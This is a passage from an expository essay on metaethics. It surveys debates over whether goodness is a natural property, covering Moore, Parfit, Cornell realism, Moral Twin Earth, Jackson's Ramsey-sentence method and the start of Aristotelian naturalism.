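The most influential reply is that the argument applies only to words. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to one property, as "temperature" and "the inverse of dS/dE" do. In *Realism and Reduction*, Schroeder (2005) explains that what a person can wonder about depends on her concepts. She can wonder whether Tully was an orator without wondering whether Cicero was, although Tully was Cicero. A reduction is a claim about properties, so what she can wonder about is the wrong test for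 it. Moore did not clearly distinguish concepts from properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common view today is that the argument has no force against naturalism unless substantially modified or extended. The argument also doesn't count against Nicholas Sturgeon's view that goodness may be a natural property that only moral words pick out. But a view like that doesn't provide a way to state an ideal in descriptive terms.

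Non-naturalists answer that goodness could not turn out to be something else. Derek Parfit, the most prominent of them in recent decades, argued that the idea of water contains a gap. Water is whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves, and chemists filled the gap when they found that H2O explains it. Temperature has a similar gap, since it is whatever two bodies share when they stop exchanging heat. Parfit thought the idea of goodness has no gap for a discovery to fill, because being good is just being good, not having whatever property does a certain job. In terms of the five tests, he denied that goodness has a descriptive role that some property could be found to fill.

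Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons support this answer with a thought experiment about a world whose lakes contain a liquid other than H2O. When people there say "water is not H2O", they are talking about their own liquid and do not contradict us. Now suppose their use of "good" responds to achievement just as ours responds to pleasure. If "good" worked like "water", they wouldn't contradict us either when they said that a pleasant but idle life is not good. But it seems clear that they would, and that we would have something to argue about if we had to plan a future together. A naturalist therefore has to find another way for "good" to pick out a natural property, or explain why the disagreement is only apparent.

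### The claim that natural and normative facts are too different

Parfit also argued that some identities are impossible whatever scientists find. *What Normativity Cannot Be* (Bedke 2020) gives two of his examples: a river could not turn out to be a sonnet, and heat could not turn out to be a shade of blue. Parfit thought it equally impossible for a normative fact, which is a fact about what matters or what people have reason to do, to turn out to be a natural fact. This argument, which he called the normativity objection, doesn't depend on what anyone can wonder about. David Enoch similarly says that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones.

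Parfit (2017) writes in *Responses* that if there were no irreducibly normative facts, nothing would matter, because we would have no reason to care about anything. He thought that in that case he would have wasted much of his life. Schroeder replied that he hadn't, because Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons*, a landmark of twentieth-century philosophy, and people who make contributions of that size have not wasted their lives. This argument does not depend on whether value is irreducible.

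*The World is Not Enough* (2019) lists several philosophers who think the normativity objection gives reductionists little reason to change their minds. Still, many people share the feeling behind the objection, and Schroeder tries to explain its source. He imagines a woman who says she believes in the Christian God because God is the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. We would call her an atheist. The strong nuclear force did not create the universe, knows nothing and cares for nobody, so her theory makes nearly everything Christians believe about God false. She could say that "created" has a special meaning when applied to God, but then she would not be saying that God created the universe in the sense Christians intended. If she redefined "created" for every use, she would also get ordinary acts of creation wrong, such as building a model from matchsticks.

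According to Schroeder, a reduction of goodness changes the subject only if it gets something true of goodness wrong. So a critic who thinks that every reduction changes the subject should name a truth about goodness that every reduction would get wrong. Schroeder doubts that anyone can, because the central truths about normative matters mostly link one normative idea to another. For example, hardly anyone now believes that people who judge an act right are always motivated to do it. Philosophers who defend such a link claim it only for rational people, and "rational" is itself a normative word.

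Schroeder first analyses all normative ideas in terms of reasons, and then proposes that a person has a reason to do something if it would help satisfy one of her desires. He offers this proposal as a synthetic identity. If it is right, all the links among normative ideas remain, but no links of meaning connect normative words to descriptive ones, which would explain why the two kinds of fact feel so different. Enoch thinks the lack of such links is better evidence for two kinds of fact than for one. That seems right if we consider the lack of links alone, but Schroeder has shown that a naturalist can expect it too, so the feeling of difference doesn't show which view is right. A drawback of his proposal is that a person has no reason to bring about a good future, and the ideal has no authority over her, if that future would not help satisfy any of her desires.

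David Copp's *Just too different* (2020) aims to explain the feeling in a different way. He distinguishes worldly facts, which are parts of how the world is, from propositional facts, which are true propositions. "Water is water" and "water is H2O" state the same worldly fact, but only the second was a scientific discovery, so they state different propositional facts. Suppose acts are wrong if and only if they undermine the general welfare. On Copp's view, "this act undermines the general welfare" and "this act is wrong" then state the same worldly fact but different propositional facts. The difference Enoch notices would be between the propositions.

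Parfit gave a surprisingly friendly reply. He took Copp to accept non-natural normative facts of the propositional kind, and said that this view partly overlaps with his own. Parfit thought normative truths resemble mathematical ones. In his view, a claim about what we have reason to do can be true without adding anything to the contents of the universe, just as arithmetic can be true even if numbers don't exist. This makes non-naturalism easier to believe, but also brings it much closer to Copp's naturalism than the talk of rivers and sonnets suggested.

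Copp also thinks non-naturalists have at least as much to explain as naturalists do. In *Morality in a natural world*, Copp (2019) complains that those who treat moral properties as a basic kind of their own seem "simply to postulate normativity". The complaint bears on the test of authority. If a person doesn't see why the pleasure of strangers should concern her, telling her that it also has a non-natural property is unlikely to help. A non-naturalist will answer that once she grasps that the property is goodness, she can't sensibly ask why it matters. That may be true, but then the authority comes from the meaning of "good", and we still lack an account of how anything in the world could fit that meaning.

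Parfit's triviality objection starts from the fact that moral claims can be informative. *Cancelling Schroeder's Implicature* (2015) illustrates it with a philosopher who believes that you have a reason to do something just when doing it would fulfil one of your desires, and who adds that having a reason is nothing more than this. Parfit objects that the addition makes the original claim trivial, because saying that you have a reason to do what fulfils your desires would then only repeat that it fulfils them. Similarly, a hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasure could not say anything substantive by claiming that pleasure is good.

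Copp and other naturalists reply that "water is H2O" was informative, although H2O has no extra property of being water. But Parfit meant something stronger by "substantive". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought a moral claim is substantive only if it ascribes an "irreducibly normative property". Hedonists never believed in such properties, so they can agree that their claim is not substantive in this sense. They only need it to be informative, as an identity can be. The triviality objection therefore doesn't seem to add much to Moore's argument.

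### Moore's ideal

Even if goodness has no definition, people can still ask which things are good. Moore's method was to imagine a universe that contains only one thing and ask whether it would be good for that universe to exist. This separates what is good in itself from what is good because of its results. Money, for example, would be worthless in a universe with nothing to buy.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concludes that by far the most valuable things we know are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He thinks this is so obvious that it might sound like a platitude. To enjoy something beautiful, a person must be aware of its beautiful qualities and respond to them with a fitting emotion. Moore thinks it would be worth little or nothing to feel the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony excites without any awareness of the notes or how they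 relate. He also thinks the same emotion can be positively bad when it is directed at something ugly.

The best cases also include a true belief that the object exists. Moore imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company, all of it unreal. He judges that a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the companions existed, partly just because the person's beliefs are false. The example resembles Nozick's experience machine, which came seventy years later, but in Moore's version the illusion is complete and permanent, so there is no worry that a machine might break.

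A true belief, an emotion and a beautiful valley may each have little value alone, and Moore thought that together they have a great deal. He called such combinations organic unities, and held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If two parts have values a and b on their own, and their combination has a further value c, the total is:

V = a + b + c

Moore gave no numbers, but suppose that admiring a valley has a value of 2 on its own, the valley has a value of 0 on its own, and admiring a valley that really exists adds a further 5. The total is 7. Now replace the admiration with a more thrilling hallucination that has a value of 3 on its own. One part has improved, but the total has fallen to 3 because nobody is admiring the valley any more. Kahneman and his colleagues could add up pleasure over time only by assuming that replacing part of an episode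 with a better part always improves the whole. If value works as Moore thought, nobody can find the value of a future by adding up the separate values of its parts.

Moore's account of affection has the same elements, except that the object is a person whose own mental qualities are good. These qualities are largely the person's appreciation of beauty and of other people, so love is partly the appreciation of someone else's appreciation. Moore generalised this into the rules that it is good to love what is good for its own sake or to hate what is evil, and evil to love what is evil or to hate what is good. A person's distress at a friend's pain therefore makes the world better in one respect, and a torturer's enjoyment makes it worse. In Bentham's sum, the distress is a loss and the enjoyment is a gain.

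Moore also thought that pain is a much greater evil than pleasure is a good. He rejected the idea, popular among idealist philosophers, that a perfect world would be purely spiritual, because enjoying nature and art involves awareness of material qualities. His list does not include achievement or changing the world in any way, as the economist John Maynard Keynes remarked. He allowed that something utterly unknown might be better than any world containing the goods we know.

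Moore describes this ideal in evaluative rather than descriptive terms, such as "beautiful", "appropriate" and "admirable". He defines the beautiful as what it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this definition turns the claim that it is good to contemplate beauty into something close to "it is good to contemplate what it is good to contemplate". A person who didn't already know which things were good could not use the definition to find out.

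A non-naturalist could describe a good future in detail, including its friendships, its music and its freedom from disease, using only descriptive words. She would still insist that the goodness of this future is a further claim, which the description does not contain. Non-naturalism therefore allows us to state exactly which futures are good, but it implies that no such statement tells us what their goodness consists in.

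It is harder to see how the goods on Moore's list could combine into a ranking. Sidgwick argued that if there are several ultimate goods, no theory can specify exactly how to weigh them against one another, and he counted this in favour of hedonism. Moore replied that philosophers should not seek "unity" and "system" at the expense of truth. Parfit accepted that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise. For example, a future rich in friendship might be neither better nor worse than a future rich in art. This might still be true if the art became slightly better, although the improved art future is clearly better than the original. No one can represent this by giving each future a single number, because the friendship future would need the same number as both art futures, whose numbers must differ. An ideal like Moore's would therefore fail the uniqueness test, at least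 in the way that utility passes it. Value may be like this, but many choices between futures would then have no best answer.

### How people could know an irreducible ideal

Nobody can detect a non-natural property with an instrument. Moore said we know basic truths about the good by intuition, meaning only that we don't infer them from anything else. He did not claim that intuition is infallible. In the preface to *Principia Ethica*, he called any attempt to argue for such a truth a sign of "confusion".

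In practice he argued for them all the time. He rejected the principle that only pleasure is good partly because it conflicts with more specific beliefs, such as the belief that some pleasures are bad. Parfit likewise thought we should consider both general principles and particular cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, a person gives up whichever she finds less credible after reflection, and repeats this until her beliefs fit together.

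Moore's changes of mind show how this works and why some people distrust it. Sidgwick had held that everything good in itself involves consciousness. Moore asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody ever sees, a beautiful one with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and an ugly one. In *Principia Ethica* he judged the beautiful world better and rejected Sidgwick's principle, although he said later in the book that beauty on its own may have no value. In *Ethics*, nine years later, he accepted the principle, which meant giving up the judgement. Both sets of beliefs are consistent, and Moore had learned no new facts about the two worlds.

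People who use the method also disagree with one another. Moore wrote that probably no one who had asked himself the question had ever doubted that affection and the appreciation of beauty are good in themselves. But Sidgwick used much the same method and concluded that only pleasure is good in itself. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help much, because mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is valid, while philosophers have not settled whether beauty matters when nobody sees it. A person's judgements about principles and about cases also come from the same upbringing, so they aren't independent in the way that temperature measurements from a gas thermometer and from the colour of a glowing furnace are.

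Naturalists can say that facts about value help to cause our beliefs about it. Sturgeon's example is that we believe Hitler was evil because he was. Non-naturalists can't easily say this. If upbringing and culture (or natural selection, in the evolutionary version of the challenge) fully explain what we believe about value, it would be a coincidence if those beliefs matched non-natural facts. Non-naturalists have replies, and many philosophers accept that we can know some things by intuition. But an irreducible ideal does worse on measurement than on any of the other four tests.

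### Two arguments from supervenience

Most non-naturalists accept that value supervenes on natural facts, meaning that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some natural fact. Some philosophers argue that this refutes non-naturalism.

Frank Jackson's argument is that supervenience, together with one further premise, makes goodness a natural property. We can apply it to whole futures. Each possible good future has a complete natural description, so call these descriptions N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on. By supervenience, any future that fits N₁ must be good, and so must any that fits N₂. Now join all the descriptions into one enormous property:

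N = N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …

In every possible world, every future with property N is good and every good future has N, so the match is not a coincidence. Jackson adds the premise that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property. It follows that being good is the same as having N and, since N is built entirely from natural properties, that goodness is natural.

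Critics deny the further premise. Every triangle must have three sides and three angles, but having three sides doesn't seem to be the same property as having three angles, since sides are not angles. Defenders of the premise reply that these are two descriptions of one property. In Parfit's example, only the number 2 could be an even prime, and only 2 could be the positive square root of 4. He grants that these are the same property in one sense of "property", but argues that they differ in a finer sense, because what it is to be the only even prime is not what it is to be the positive square root of 4. If goodness and N are the same only in the coarser sense, a non-naturalist can accept Jackson's conclusion without giving up non-naturalism.

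Critics also doubt that N is a natural property, or a property at all. We can define a "teacane" as anything that is a teaspoon or a hurricane, but teacanes have nothing interesting in common for scientists to discover. Similarly, the futures on Jackson's list may have nothing in common except that they are good.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to help anyone ground an ideal. Nobody could write N down, and we couldn't decide whether a description belonged on the list without already knowing whether a future that fitted it would be good. Jackson tries to say more with a theory of moral terms, but that theory doesn't follow from this argument.

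Tristram McPherson's argument develops an idea of R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, that supervenience needs explaining, and it doesn't rely on the premise about properties. We normally expect separate things to be able to vary separately. A vase can keep its shape while someone changes its colour, and if vases of the same shape always had to be the same colour, we would want to know why. A naturalist can easily explain why value never varies while the natural facts stay the same, since she counts value among the natural facts. A non-naturalist thinks that goodness is something further, so she needs another explanation. Without one, she must accept that one kind of fact necessarily determines another for no reason, which counts heavily against her view. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson goes through the possible responses and concludes that few are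 attractive.

Russ Shafer-Landau and Enoch appeal to moral laws to explain supervenience. If there is a law that suffering is bad, then two worlds with the same suffering must be equally bad in that respect, much as two physical systems that start in the same state and obey the same deterministic laws must develop in the same way. But this explanation works only if the moral laws are the same in every possible world, since otherwise two worlds could match in every natural fact and still differ in value. We then need to know why the laws could not have been different, which is very close to the question McPherson asked.

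Other non-naturalists look for the explanation in the nature of the properties themselves. Stephanie Leary proposes hybrid properties that connect natural facts to value. It would be part of such a property's nature that certain natural facts are enough for something to have it, and that having it is enough to make the thing good or bad. This would explain the connection, but it is fair to ask what reason we have to believe in these properties, other than that they would explain it.

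Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen instead deny supervenience. They hold that moral principles are necessary only in a weaker sense, which they call normative necessity. A stone that falls upwards is physically impossible but involves no contradiction, and stones could have fallen upwards in a universe with different laws. Fine and Rosen think moral principles could similarly have been different. If so, then in the widest sense of "possible", there is a possible world identical to ours down to the last particle in which the bank manager who embezzles his client's money does nothing wrong. McPherson's and Jackson's arguments both depend on supervenience, so both would fail.

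Sturgeon is a naturalist, but he thinks this is a reasonable thing for a non-naturalist to say. He accepts supervenience only because it follows from naturalism, and he sees no reason why anyone else should accept it. But most people believe, without relying on a theory, that if one act was wrong and another was right, there must be some other difference between them. Fine and Rosen can say that this is true of any two acts in our world, and of acts in every world with the same moral principles. Their view has the odd consequence that even a complete description of a future's natural facts would not guarantee that it was good, unless we also assumed that it had the same moral principles as our world.

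## The view that goodness is a natural property like health

Moore inferred that goodness is not a natural property because every attempt to define it in natural terms seemed to fail. In the 1980s a group of philosophers agreed that goodness has no such definition but denied that this makes it non-natural. Health has no short definition either, but it is a natural property of living things. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, argues that goodness is natural in the same way. Philosophers call this view Cornell realism because Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon all worked or studied at Cornell University.

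The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Cornell realists think we recognise goodness in the same way we recognise health. We can't see health directly, and signs of it such as rosy cheeks can mislead, because a person with a fever can have them too. We recognise health by its causes, such as food and clean water, and by its effects, such as energy and long life. On their view, pleasure and honesty similarly tend to add to goodness, and peace and flourishing tend to result from it.

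### The cluster of human goods

Biologists can rarely define a species by features that every member has and nothing else has. Most tigers have stripes and four legs, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. The features of tigers occur together largely because tigers breed with one another. Boyd calls a kind like this a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. The properties in such a cluster tend to occur together, either because some of them help cause the others or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. Only research can show which properties and mechanisms belong to a given cluster.

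Boyd hypothesizes that moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical or medical. The others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic appreciation and expression, and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. For example, friends who trust one another work together more easily, which can leave them more time for music and sport, where they make more friends. Boyd suggests that social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy, equal social relations, courtesy and easy access to education also help to keep the goods together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens whatever unites them. He compares promoting the goods to designing a car, where speed, comfort and economy can conflict, but a good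 engineer balances them and looks for inventions that improve them all.

The cluster belongs to a society, because Boyd thinks satisfying one person's needs tends to make other people's easier to satisfy. His ideal therefore applies to a whole future as well as to a single life, though it includes no method for weighing a large population against a smaller, happier one. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote a similar account by Brink, who suggests that moral properties are those that bear on the "maintenance and flourishing" of human beings.

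Boyd acknowledges that his view rests on optimistic claims about psychology and society, and he looks to history for evidence of them. People couldn't discover how much art matters to them until some had the leisure to make it, and he thinks experience of the first limited democracies helped people see how wrong slavery was. He adds that the first socialist societies were only beginning to provide evidence about the value of equality. Such evidence is hard to use, since people have drawn opposite conclusions from the history of those societies.

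Clustering alone doesn't make things good, since poverty, illness and illiteracy also sustain one another. Boyd's cluster differs in that its members satisfy important human needs, so his account depends heavily on what a need is. If a need is something a person can't survive without, art isn't one, but if it is something she can't live well without, the account relies on a judgement about living well. We could instead count as a need anything whose absence reliably makes people ill or miserable. That is close to a descriptive definition, but it makes misery the basic evil and brings the view nearer to hedonism.

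The goods may also fail to cluster. Boyd describes a case in which human nature allows two stable ways of life, each of which neglects some goods to secure others. One could offer close communities with little personal freedom, for instance, and the other freedom with weaker ties. Each society would teach its children to feel most strongly the needs it cares about most, and no reform could combine the two ways of life. Boyd accepts that moral realism, as philosophers usually understand it, would then be false.

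### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's reply

In 1977 Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts, unlike scientific ones, explain none of our observations. Suppose a doctor looks at a child's rash and thinks "measles". The measles virus is part of the best explanation of what she sees, so what she sees is evidence of the virus. Now suppose she watches a shopkeeper short-change a blind customer and thinks "that's wrong". We can explain this thought by what the shopkeeper did and the doctor's existing attitudes, perhaps from her upbringing. We don't seem to need the further fact that the act was wrong. If she would have had the same thought even if nothing were right or wrong, her thought is not evidence that anything is right or wrong.

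Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. In his example, Hitler's evil character explains his actions, which in turn explain why we believe he was evil. Peter Railton, another naturalist, argues that a society that ignores the interests of some of its members is more prone to revolution, so its immorality can help to explain why a revolution happened.

Harman's supporters can answer that Hitler's hatred, ambition and indifference to suffering explain his actions completely, and that calling these traits evil adds nothing. But we could say the same about health. The state of a patient's heart, lungs and blood may fully explain why she recovered quickly from an operation, and it is still true that she recovered quickly because she was healthy. Calling her healthy also identifies something she shares with other patients who recovered quickly, even if their bodies differ in detail.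 "Evil" might be useful in the same way, if people with quite different psychologies do similar kinds of harm. Sturgeon's reply is therefore a good defence of moral explanations, but he assumes that Hitler's traits amounted to evil, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that there are any moral facts.

Boyd holds that observation plays the same role in ethics as it does in science. He includes introspection and the sympathy by which we notice how other people are doing. What people observe in this way depends on what they already believe, but scientists also rely on existing theories to design and interpret experiments. The method works in science only because some early theories were roughly true. Boyd argues that early beliefs about human needs had a better chance of being roughly true than early chemistry did, because evolution explains why people can recognise many of their own and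 each other's needs. This is convincing for needs such as hunger and friendship, but less so for the needs of distant strangers, since noticing those did little for anyone's survival.

### Natural but not definable

When Cornell realists say they reject reduction, they usually mean, as Sturgeon does, that goodness is natural but nobody can define it in non-moral words. Jonathan Dancy calls this one-term naturalism, because it implies that the only term for goodness is a moral one. If asked which natural property goodness is, a one-term naturalist can reply that it is goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as coherent and complete, but the answer doesn't help someone who wants to know which futures are good.

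One reason for the view is that goodness, like health, can take very different physical forms. A healthy alien might have a body nothing like a healthy human's, and a kept promise has little in common physically with a nutritious meal. Adams (2003), in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence*, finds another reason in Boyd's work. The causal role of an ethical property is complex and consists largely of relations to other ethical properties, so defining one in non-moral terms means dealing with the others too. Boyd offers a list of goods, much of it close to descriptive, but treats it as a hypothesis for research to revise.

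If this is right, nobody can write down a finished description of a good future and aim at it. At best, we could keep a list of indicators, as doctors do for health, and revise it as we learn more. The list might include how many people have close friends and how much control they have over their work. Indicators can mislead when people aim at them directly, just as make-up can give a sick patient rosy cheeks. A government could raise the number of friendships that people report without making anyone less lonely.

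Clusters also have borderline cases. When one species is evolving into another, some animals don't clearly belong to either, and a sharper definition would only hide this. Medical theory can settle some hard questions about which of two people is healthier, but it leaves others open. Boyd thinks "good" is vague in the same way, especially in imaginary cases far from ordinary life. He expects rival moral theories to imply the same judgments about most actual cases, because the goods they emphasise usually occur together. But new technology could separate those goods, for example by giving people the pleasures of friendship without any friends. The more a future differs from the present, the more likely it is that the question of whether it is better has no answer.

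### What connects the word to the property

If "good" has no definition, something else must connect the word to the property. Boyd proposes that a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use. "Water" referred to H2O long before anyone had heard of H2O, because H2O was what people drank and swam in, and this shaped what they said about water. A property regulates a word's use if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, teaching that passes on roughly correct beliefs, and deference to experts. So "good" refers to the cluster of human goods if facts about those goods have shaped what people call good. We could understand the word perfectly without knowing that it refers to this cluster, which would explain why Moore's questions seem open.

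The theory allows for large mistakes about goodness. Most people have probably believed that morality comes from God. Boyd assumes for his argument that they were wrong, but he thinks they were still talking about goodness, as biologists before Darwin were talking about species. The divine right of kings is a harder case, because in the sixteenth century the interests of kings and aristocrats seem to have determined what people said about it. Boyd replies that the doctrine could persuade people, and so be useful to kings, only because talk of rights was often connected with ordinary people's needs.

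### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons state the theory as two claims: for each moral word, exactly one natural property causally regulates how humans use it, and the word refers to that property even when we use it to talk about imaginary situations. Their objection, first published in the early 1990s, adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where "water" refers to a liquid other than H2O, so people there who say "water is not H2O" don't contradict us.

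On Moral Twin Earth, people use moral words to praise, to blame and to guide their actions, as we do, but a different property regulates the words. Suppose, as *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) does, that our use of "right" responds to whether an act maximises happiness. The twins' use might respond to whether an act follows certain rules, including a rule against killing. Now imagine that somebody could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. The argument goes like this:

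1. If causal regulation determines what moral words refer to, "right" refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to following the rules on Moral Twin Earth.
2. So when a visitor from Earth says that pushing the man is right and a local says that it is not right, both can be correct, and they don't disagree.
3. But they do disagree. They accept the same facts about the trolley and are arguing about what to do.
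4. So causal regulation does not determine what moral words refer to.

Horgan and Timmons call a relativist theory "chauvinistic" if it treats real disagreements as misunderstandings in this way. They conclude that Cornell realists, who set out to defend the objectivity of morality, have ended up as relativists.

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2018) makes a similar argument that doesn't require two communities to talk to each other. In the example, the survivor of a spaceship crash doesn't know which planet she comes from, and it seems to her that pushing the man would be wrong. A nurse then tells her that she comes from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, so the crash must have scrambled her moral judgement. The survivor can believe the nurse and still wonder whether pushing the man is right. If Boyd's theory were correct, what the nurse told her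 would answer that question.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, naturalists usually reply either by explaining away the intuition that the two sides disagree or by changing the theory of moral language. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. One reason to doubt the intuition is that we describe the twins with our own word "right", which may lead us to assume, before we have thought about it, that their word means the same as ours.

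A stronger reply draws on Boyd's claim that we recognise a foreign word as a moral one by its use in discussions of human goods and harms. If the twins' word has nothing to do with these, we shouldn't translate it as "right". If it does, the same cluster may regulate both words, in which case at least one side is mistaken about it. This probably covers many real disagreements between cultures. But we can imagine twins whose word is connected with human welfare yet is regulated mainly by a different property from ours, and they still seem to disagree with us.

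Other naturalists change the theory. Rubin (2015), in *Normatively Enriched Moral Meta-Semantics*, examines proposals that use normative facts to help determine what moral words refer to. If those facts are the same on both planets, the words could refer to the same property. But explaining what "good" refers to would then require normative words, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to state an ideal in descriptive terms. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* instead proposes an Aristotelian theory on which "good" always means good of a certain kind, just as "large" means large for a mouse or large for an elephant. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, rejects Horgan and Timmons's argument but finds other serious problems in Boyd's theory. If naturalists abandon the theory, they need a new way to find out which natural property goodness is, since they can no longer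 just investigate what regulates the word.

A bolder reply is to accept that the two communities are talking about different things. Sharon Street describes communities whose evaluative words refer to different properties, with no independent standard to decide whose sense of "good" is better. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson asks why this should rule out both communities stating mind-independent truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees with him and quotes Boyd in support. Williamson seems right about truth, but a practical problem remains. If Earth and Moral Twin Earth had to choose a future together, they could agree that one plan is good in Earth's sense and the other is good in Moral Twin Earth's, and still not know which to choose.

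Boyd partly answers the question of why anyone should care about the property he describes. He accepts that a being, even a human one, could understand every fact about goodness and be indifferent to it. But he thinks indifferent people are usually poor judges of what is good, because we mostly learn how others are faring by imagining ourselves in their situation, which also makes us care about them. He allows for exceptions, such as con artists who understand people without sympathising with them. His answer also applies only where people feel sympathy, and few feel much for those who will live a thousand years from now.

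### Jackson's method

Frank Jackson argues from supervenience that goodness is some natural property, and he also has a method for finding out which one. Unlike the Cornell realists, he thinks we can define moral words if we define them all together. His model is again water. Platitudes about water, such as that it falls as rain, describe a role, and chemists discover what fills that role.

Moral platitudes are harder to use because many of them contain several moral words, as in "courageous people are more likely to do what is right". Others connect moral words with descriptions, as in "pain is bad", or with motives, as in "people usually have some desire to do what they judge right". Jackson collects all of these and replaces each moral word with its own variable. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and moral properties are whichever properties make it true.

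Suppose there were only three platitudes:

1. A life of nothing but pain is not good.
2. A virtue is a trait that tends to give other people good lives.
3. Parents usually want good lives for their children.

If we replace "good" with g and "virtue" with v, we get:

*There are properties g and v such that a life of nothing but pain lacks g, a trait has v if and only if it tends to give other people lives with g, and parents usually want their children's lives to have g.*

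This sentence contains no moral words, so we can look for properties that fit it.

| Candidate for g | Does a life of nothing but pain lack it? | Do parents usually want it for their children? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting at least eighty years | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Containing no experiences | Yes | No |
| Containing more pleasure than pain | Yes | Yes |
| Giving the person what she most wants | Yes, if she wants the pain to stop | Yes |

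Only the last two candidates pass. The platitude about virtue can't rule out either one, because each has its own matching v. If g is having more pleasure than pain, v is the tendency to give other people lives like that. If g is getting what one most wants, v is the tendency to help others get what they most want. Two assignments therefore fit the sentence equally well, and "good" has no unique referent.

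More platitudes would help, since the method is meant to use platitudes and facts together to eliminate candidates. Suppose we add the platitude that honesty is a virtue, and researchers find that comforting lies increase people's pleasure but keep them from what they most want, which includes knowing the truth. Honesty then has v only on the second assignment, so the pleasure candidate is eliminated. But a hedonist could reject the new platitude, or say that honesty is only usually a virtue.

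Adding platitudes that connect moral words only with each other would not be enough to settle which properties the words refer to. "Good is the opposite of bad", "right acts bring about good" and "wrong acts bring about bad" all stay true if we swap "good" with "bad" and "right" with "wrong", just as inverted preferences still satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Horgan and Timmons, discussing Brink's version of naturalism, suggest that a moral theory could pick out unique properties if it connected moral words with non-moral ones in many ways. Ordinary morality may be rich enough for this, but nobody has written it all down and checked. Jackson also accepts properties that come close enough to satisfying the platitudes, which makes it more likely that some set of properties fits, but also that several do.

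The natural property that matches goodness may be too complicated to write down. Jackson compares goodness to baldness. No short description covers every arrangement of hair that counts as bald, but we can usually recognise a bald person.

People also disagree about the platitudes themselves. Jackson appeals to the platitudes of "mature folk morality", which is what our morality would become after we had removed its inconsistencies and talked through our disagreements. Nobody knows yet what it will contain, and he thinks this is why the question of whether pleasure is good still seems open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Nick Zangwill thinks that someone who rejected the mature consensus might understand moral words perfectly well and just disagree. Stephen Yablo asks what "mature" means. If it means whatever people end up believing, they could end up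 believing something terrible. If it means the result of a good process of reflection, the definition contains an evaluative word. Jackson could try to specify the process in neutral terms, such as a certain number of years of discussion with accurate information and no threats, but then he would need to explain why we should trust its results.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* counts Jackson's view among those that Moral Twin Earth threatens. If we and the people of Moral Twin Earth developed different mature moralities, "good" could refer to one property here and another there. The same could happen to two groups of people on Earth. Jackson concedes that his method leads to relativism if moral views never converge, and he can only hope that they will.

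## The view that flourishing is a fact about human nature

Cornell realists start by asking what property goodness in general is, while naturalists who follow Aristotle think we should start with the kind of creature whose good we want to know. People learned by studying oaks and wolves that oaks thrive when they have deep roots and wolves thrive when they hunt in packs. If humans also have a characteristic way of living, a flourishing human might be one who lives that way well, and eudaimonia, or flourishing, would then be a fact about our species.

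### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle begins with things that have something to do. A good eye sees well. A good horse runs well, carries its rider and faces the enemy. In both cases the thing's excellence, or virtue, is whatever makes it perform its function well. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. If a thing has a function, it is good when it performs that function well.
2. Human beings have a function, which is the activity distinctive of them.
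3. Plants also grow and other animals also perceive, but only humans reason.
4. So the human function is activity guided by reason.
5. So the human good is to perform this activity well, which takes virtues such as courage and justice.

The first premise seems obvious for eyes and horses because animals use eyes to see and people use horses to ride. It is less clear that a whole human being is for anything. In the third premise, Aristotle selects reasoning from the many things that only humans do, which also include forging banknotes and building prisons. Eudaimonia should also be good for the person who has it, whereas a hammer doesn't benefit from hammering well. Aristotle therefore needs a further argument that a good human also has a good life.

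Smith (2026), in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, argues that other ancient philosophers also based happiness partly on facts about human nature and partly on how a person thinks and feels, so that nobody could flourish without knowing it. But Socrates, Aristotle and the Stoics thought happiness consists in virtue, while Epicurus and the Sceptics thought it consists in tranquillity. So they didn't arrive at a single ideal by looking to human nature, though they also knew far less about it than we do.

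### Judging a living thing by how its kind lives

The best-known modern version of the view comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. *Conversations on Ethics* (Voorhoeve 2009) explains that her early work attacked the idea that people can attach any value they like to the facts. She argued that only considerations about human good and harm can count as moral ones. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she added an account of what human good is, drawing on the philosopher Michael Thompson.

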